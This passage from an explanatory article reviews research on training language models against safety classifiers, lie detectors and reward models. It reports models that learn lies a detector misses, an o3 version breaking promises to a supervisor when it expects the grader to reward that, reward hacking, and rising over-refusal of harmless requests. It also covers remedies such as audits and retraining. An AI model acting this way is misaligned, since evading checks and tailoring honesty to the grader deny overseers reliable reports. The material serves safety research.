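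Lee and colleagues found that the same reward can have opposite effects on different models. They measured refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. With the probability reward, Qwen's refusals rose from 18% to 48% and 77%, while Llama's fell from 29% to 26% and 16%. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists over-refusal and template collapse (falling back on stock answers) among the main ways that models exploit safety rewards when they answer questions about images.

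Detoxifying a language model can make it worse at handling subjects that matter more to some people than to others. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2 and measured perplexity, or how poorly the model predicts a text. With one method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English (the paper's term for English associated with white Americans) and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

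Stronger treatment widened a similar gap between dialects. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and one method raised the ratio to almost 400 at its strongest setting. All the treated models were also more likely to change the topic when prompts were in African-American English. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering the training data harmed predictions most for text about minority groups and text in African-American English.

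Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the classifiers' training data. Many toxic comments attack minorities, and annotators often misread African-American English as toxic, so a classifier learns to associate harmless words with abuse. A model that avoids those words behaves like the indifferent writer in strategic classification, who can easily change the subject. This hurts people who want to talk about that subject, many of whom would have used a code instead if their own posts had been moderated.

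### Harm that is too rare to train away

Training can fail to remove harmful outputs, even ones the classifier recognises, if the model rarely produces them. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, showed this with a tiny model that completed one sentence with at most two tokens. There were so few possible outputs that they could calculate the exact probability of the model producing any word on a list of bad words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first, then hardly at all, because training directly lowers the probability only of outputs that the model samples.

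Zhao and colleagues then trained a second model to find outputs with low rewards, so that the first could learn to avoid them. This lowered the probability of bad words much further without reducing the average reward. In tests with models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, the method also gave a better balance between average performance and the risk of very bad outputs, even though the main model received only half as many training updates.

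The method can't do the same for a blind spot, because it searches for outputs that the reward model gives low scores. A harmful answer that a classifier confidently passes has a high score, so the search would move away from it. With a safety classifier, the method could remove more of the visible harm but leave the missed amount unchanged, which would further raise the missed share of the remaining harm. To reduce the missed amount directly, developers need another way to find the harm that their classifier passes.

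## When does training against a detector improve behaviour instead of teaching evasion?

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained language models in a setting where a lie that a detector missed earned the highest reward. Some of the models mostly told the truth, while others lied in more than 85% of their answers. This is a harder test than training on a safety classifier alone, because something other than the detector favoured the bad behaviour, which is exactly the condition under which the mathematics predicts evasion.

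### How many lies the detector catches

The team built about 65,000 scenarios. Each gives an AI assistant background facts and a question, with one truthful answer and one that contradicts the facts. In one scenario, an app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant can admit the mistake or deny it.

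Simulated reviewers then chose between the two answers. Cundy and Gleave imagined a company with cheap reviewers, who prefer a lie if nothing warns them about it, and expensive reviewers, who recognise lies. Any answer the detector flags goes to an expensive reviewer. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1.

The detector was a simple classifier that used the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the model processed an answer. During labelling, this activity came from the original model rather than the one being trained, so the model in training could escape detection only by changing what it wrote. The results are therefore relevant to classifiers that read text.

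The team varied the detector's true-positive rate, the share of lies it catches, and compared two training methods. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares eight of the model's own answers to each question, as in Lee and colleagues' runs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the fixed pairs of answers and the reviewers' choices, without having it try out answers of its own. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

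| Training method | True-positive rate | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers, so two of these models became more honest. With GRPO, the outcome changed abruptly at a true-positive rate somewhere between 60% and 75%, according to the paper. Below that rate, models lied most of the time and nearly always got past the detector used in their training.

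These models must have learned which lies would pass. If a model lies without having learned this, each lie scores 2 − 3t points on average, where t is the detector's true-positive rate. The truth scores 1 point, so such lying scores higher only when t is below one third. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, it would have scored lower than the truth, yet the model in the table lied 93% of the time.

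GRPO's rewards came from a reward model that had learned to predict the reviewers' choices. When the detector catches nearly every lie, the training data contain few undetected ones, so the reward model can't learn much about what sets them apart. In a variant with a more accurate reward model, when the detector's true-positive rate was 70%, the reward model recognised about 55% of undetected lies and the trained models lied roughly 90% of the time. At a rate of 88%, those figures were about 35% and 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the difference in recognition fully explains such a large drop in lying.

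With the more accurate reward model, the detector also had to catch about 75% of lies, instead of about 60%, before models became honest. This should concern developers who use a classifier's score directly as the reward, because there is then no imperfect reward model to make the lies that the classifier catches harder to distinguish from those it misses.

Even in the best result, the amount of undetected lying may well have risen, although the model lied less often. If a detector with a 95% true-positive rate had caught that share of the original model's lies, the lies it missed would have made up about 1% of all answers. After training, 8% of answers were lies, and their detector scores looked much like those of honest answers.

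Raising a detector's true-positive rate also raises the number of false alarms. Cundy and Gleave's detector caught about 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% when it wrongly flagged 1%. To catch more than 99% of lies, it had to flag over 10% of truthful answers. If 100 of 1,000 answers were lies, moving from the second setting to the third would catch about eight more lies and add at least 80 false alarms.

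In the main experiment, false alarms only wasted the expensive reviewers' time. The team also tried trusting the detector without review, which would save 48,600 expensive labels in a typical set-up with 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful answers. In these preliminary runs, lying became more common again when the true-positive rate rose above 90%. At those rates the detector was penalising many truthful answers, which may have given the reward model extra information about the wording that triggers the detector.

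### How far and how freely the model can change

The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. When the detector had a true-positive rate of about 70%, the rate of lying fell toward zero as the team increased the penalty's coefficient. With a coefficient below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At 0.001, the model was dishonest and every answer followed the same stock template. When the detector's true-positive rate was about 90%, the coefficient mattered much less.

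The penalty helped because it pulled the model toward one that was fairly honest. But Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the largest models could use such a strong penalty, since the coefficients used to train reasoning models have kept falling.

DPO was much less sensitive to both settings. Its models lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic true-positive rates, and in fewer than 10% at every KL coefficient tested with a good detector. A model trained with DPO sees only one pair of answers per question and gets no feedback on its own attempts, so it has little chance to learn what gets past the detector. It can still pick up the reviewers' general preference for lies, which probably explains why lying increased gradually as the detector got worse. However, methods that let a model learn from its own answers usually produce better models.

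All these results come from one dataset and one narrow kind of lie. Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size. This type of detector recognises larger models' lies more easily, but larger reward models should need fewer examples to learn which lies get past it. It is unclear which effect would dominate in a current model. The team recommends using a detector that catches over 90% of lies, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest model, and a training method with little exploration. It also recommends keeping a separate detector out of training to check for evasion.

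A graded reward probably also helps to improve behaviour instead of teaching evasion, since the only significant rises in missed harm with the Jev judge came from pass-or-fail rewards. Cundy and Gleave also cite earlier research in which penalising a model's visible reasoning hid a fault without removing it.

### When good behaviour depends on the grader

A reward-seeking model can behave well in training because it correctly predicts what its grader rewards. In one of their tests on o3, Højmark and colleagues measured how much this matters for honesty. They took an early and a late version of the model, neither of which had received safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders want honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished. Each copy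 was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

| Promises broken | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was much more willing than the earlier one to break its promise if it believed the grader would reward that, but also more honest if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A good detector could therefore get excellent behaviour from such a model throughout training and testing, but the model might behave differently once it concluded that nobody was checking or that the checker was easy to fool. A second test, in which the model decided whether to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

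More varied training may not solve the problem. A model that correctly predicts what its grader wants gets the same reward as one that shares the developer's aims, so the reward can't distinguish them. The tendency to follow the grader's preference also varies a lot between models. In a test of neutral coding styles, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the same comparison, the shift for Kimi K2.5, another open model, rose from 2 to 15 points. None of these tests involved a safety classifier, so they show how good results against a detector could mislead, but not how often this happens.

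### Retraining the classifier on what it missed

The most obvious remedy, and the one platforms use, is to collect the texts that got through and train the classifier on them. Wen and colleagues did this after training their model to write implicitly toxic replies. They took 4,000 human-labelled replies, half from GPT-3.5 and half from the trained model, and added them to the training data of the existing classifier that had supplied the penalty during the model's training. The table gives the percentage of toxic replies that each version of the classifier caught.

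| Source of the toxic replies | Existing classifier | Retrained without the trained model's replies | Retrained on all the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The older dataset | 75.2% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.9% | 80.1% | 82.3% |
| The trained model | 9.8% | 71.6% | 78.7% |

After retraining, the classifier missed 21% of the trained model's toxic replies, down from about 90%. Most of that improvement didn't require any text from the trained model, because the classifier had mainly lacked examples of indirect toxicity, which another model could supply. A developer could therefore do much of this retraining before a model has learned to evade the classifier.

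The test covered only toxic replies, so it didn't measure false alarms. A classifier that flagged every reply would have scored 100%. Wen and colleagues also didn't train their model against the new classifier to see whether it would learn to evade it.

Kang and colleagues also tested their retrained detector on harmless posts. They trained a Qwen model on toxic replies from their own generator and harmless posts from public collections. On five public test sets, it classified an average of 91.97% of posts correctly, compared with 90.83% for the same model trained on a mixture of the five collections. The new detector did better than the model trained on the mixture on three test sets and worse on two.

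The paper reports only overall accuracy, so the false-alarm rate is uncertain. Each test set contained 1,000 toxic and 500 harmless posts, and the new detector made about 120 mistakes per set. If all of them were false alarms, it would have wrongly flagged 24% of the harmless posts. The test sets also consisted of public posts, so the result doesn't show how well the detector catches text from the model trained to evade detectors.

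In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the cycle for four rounds with small models to see whether retraining ends it. In each round, the current language model wrote pairs of answers, and a large reward model, standing in for human judges, chose between them. The researchers trained a new, smaller reward model on these choices, then trained the language model against it. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the large model's scores served as the true reward.

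The gap between the small reward model's scores and the true reward narrowed with each round. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero when training moved the language model far from its starting point, but by the fourth it stayed positive. Improvements were small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth whatever the team tried. On this evidence, retraining considerably reduces overoptimisation but does not eliminate it.

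Reward models did best when they trained on the data from every round, and worse when they trained on only the newest data. A platform that updates its filter should likewise keep the old codes in the training data. The team got the most reliable results by restarting the language model from its original state in every round. When they continued from the previous round's model, it often failed to recover from the habits it had learned, and the average true reward stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds.

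A developer can discard a model that has learned to evade the classifier and train the original model again with a better classifier. A platform can't do this with its users, who remember their codes. Developers can also collect a model's answers immediately, while platforms have to wait for moderators to notice a new code. For both reasons, retraining the classifier should work better against models than against people. However, each round requires new labels and a larger training set, and the developer loses any useful progress the discarded model had made.

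### Using several judges at once

A model that has to satisfy several judges can't benefit from an error that only one of them makes. Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that combining reward models reduced the exploitation of errors, and that this worked better when the reward models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But some forms of exploitation persisted in every combination because all the reward models in it made similar mistakes.

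*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same limit. Several models evaluated another model's solutions to mathematics problems, and their combined judgment supplied the reward. This reward was smoother than one from a single evaluator, but in both cases the reward kept rising late in training while the share of correct solutions fell.

We can estimate how much a group of judges is worth from how often they err together. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they carry about as much information as n independent judges, where

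n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language-model judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), while nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed one divided by the average correlation, which is about 2.6 here.

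Choosing more varied judges helps somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. These figures don't come from judgments of harm, but Lee and colleagues found a similar overlap among safety classifiers.

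Some developers look for answers on which judges disagree, since disagreement suggests that at least one judge is wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains mathematically why this can't reveal a blind spot that all the judges share. It splits the judges' errors into a part they have in common and a part specific to each judge. Disagreement reflects only the specific part, but the common part changes the average score, so a model trained on that score can exploit it. For example, if three judges all score a harmful answer 0.5 too high, they agree perfectly, and checking for disagreement would miss the error.

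The number of false alarms depends on how a developer combines the judges' verdicts. If one flag is enough, three judges that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless answers could together flag up to 6%. Requiring two flags would lower that figure but let through harmful answers that only one judge flags. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that groups of reward models also often take more computation to train or run. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the reward models from all rounds was no better than using the latest one, although combinations gained more with larger reward models.

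### Searching for the classifier's errors

Zhao and colleagues' method searches for outputs with low rewards. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead train a second language model, the adversary, to write bad answers that a reward model scores highly. They then train the reward model to give those answers lower scores.

The adversary needs some signal that an answer is bad, and the team takes it from another reward model. If R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ is the score from the other one, the adversary's reward is

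R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ is above the average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Otherwise, the adversary receives a much lower reward. The team set λ between 8 and 12, so the adversary gains most from answers that the second reward model scores very poorly.

The attack worked on three leading reward models. Human judges rated between 79% and 100% of the adversary's answers worse than ordinary answers that the reward model had scored lower. One reward model, for instance, gave high scores to text without punctuation. The team then added about 1,000 of the adversary's answers to the training data as examples of bad answers, retrained the reward model and repeated the search. After two rounds, the adversary no longer succeeded.

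Language models trained against the improved reward model kept getting better for two to three times as many steps before they began to exploit its errors, so the method delays the problem but does not prevent it. Their best performance during training was only slightly higher. The method used about three times as much computing time as ordinary training (672 hours on one type of graphics processor, compared with 224). The team did not report a false-alarm rate, but the reward model's score on the safety part of a standard test barely changed, from 85.4 to 85.1. Adding many more than 1,000 of the adversary's answers made the trained models worse, perhaps because the answers were too similar.

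The adversary can find an error only if the two reward models disagree about it. If the method were applied to safety classifiers, it would search for answers that one classifier passes and another flags. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the other classifiers also missed about half of the harmful answers that Jev missed, and this kind of search would not target those answers.

### Auditing what passed

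People can also audit a random sample of the answers that a classifier passed. This is the only one of these remedies that doesn't use a classifier to choose which answers to check, so a model can't avoid selection by changing its wording. The auditors must still recognise harm, and the two people who labelled answers for Lee and colleagues often disagreed.

A random audit can estimate how much harm is getting through with fairly little work. If 300 randomly chosen answers that the detector passed contain nothing harmful, a developer can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of all passed answers are harmful. Ruling out a rate of 0.5% with the same confidence takes about 600 answers. An audit takes auditors' time, but it doesn't block any harmless answers. It also finds new kinds of missed harm sooner, which shortens the part of the lag that faster retraining can't reduce.

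Using random checks to discourage bad behaviour takes far more work. With Cundy and Gleave's rewards, a lie earns 2 − 3c points on average if expensive reviewers check a random fraction c of all answers. Lying stops paying only when they check more than a third. The paper compares this with spending the same number of expensive labels on training a detector and reviewing what it flags:

| Share of answers that are lies | Lies used to train the detector | Expensive labels, out of 120,000 answers | Would random checks make honesty pay? |
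|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 54,600 (46%) | Yes |
| 10% | 3,000 | 40,680 (34%) | Barely |
| 10% | 300 | 18,000 (15%) | No |

The average rewards printed in the paper differ from those its formula gives, but they lead to the same conclusions. In all three cases, the detector catches 80% of lies and makes lying unprofitable, as long as the model doesn't learn which lies get past it. The detector therefore uses reviewers more efficiently until the model adapts to it, after which random checks are more dependable.

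Audits can also supply examples for retraining a classifier, but they do so slowly when harm is rare. In the second row of the table, reviewers use 30,000 of the 40,680 labels to find 3,000 lies. Wen and colleagues used 2,000 replies from their trained model. If 1% of passed answers were harmful, auditors would have to read about 200,000 passed answers to find 2,000 harmful ones.
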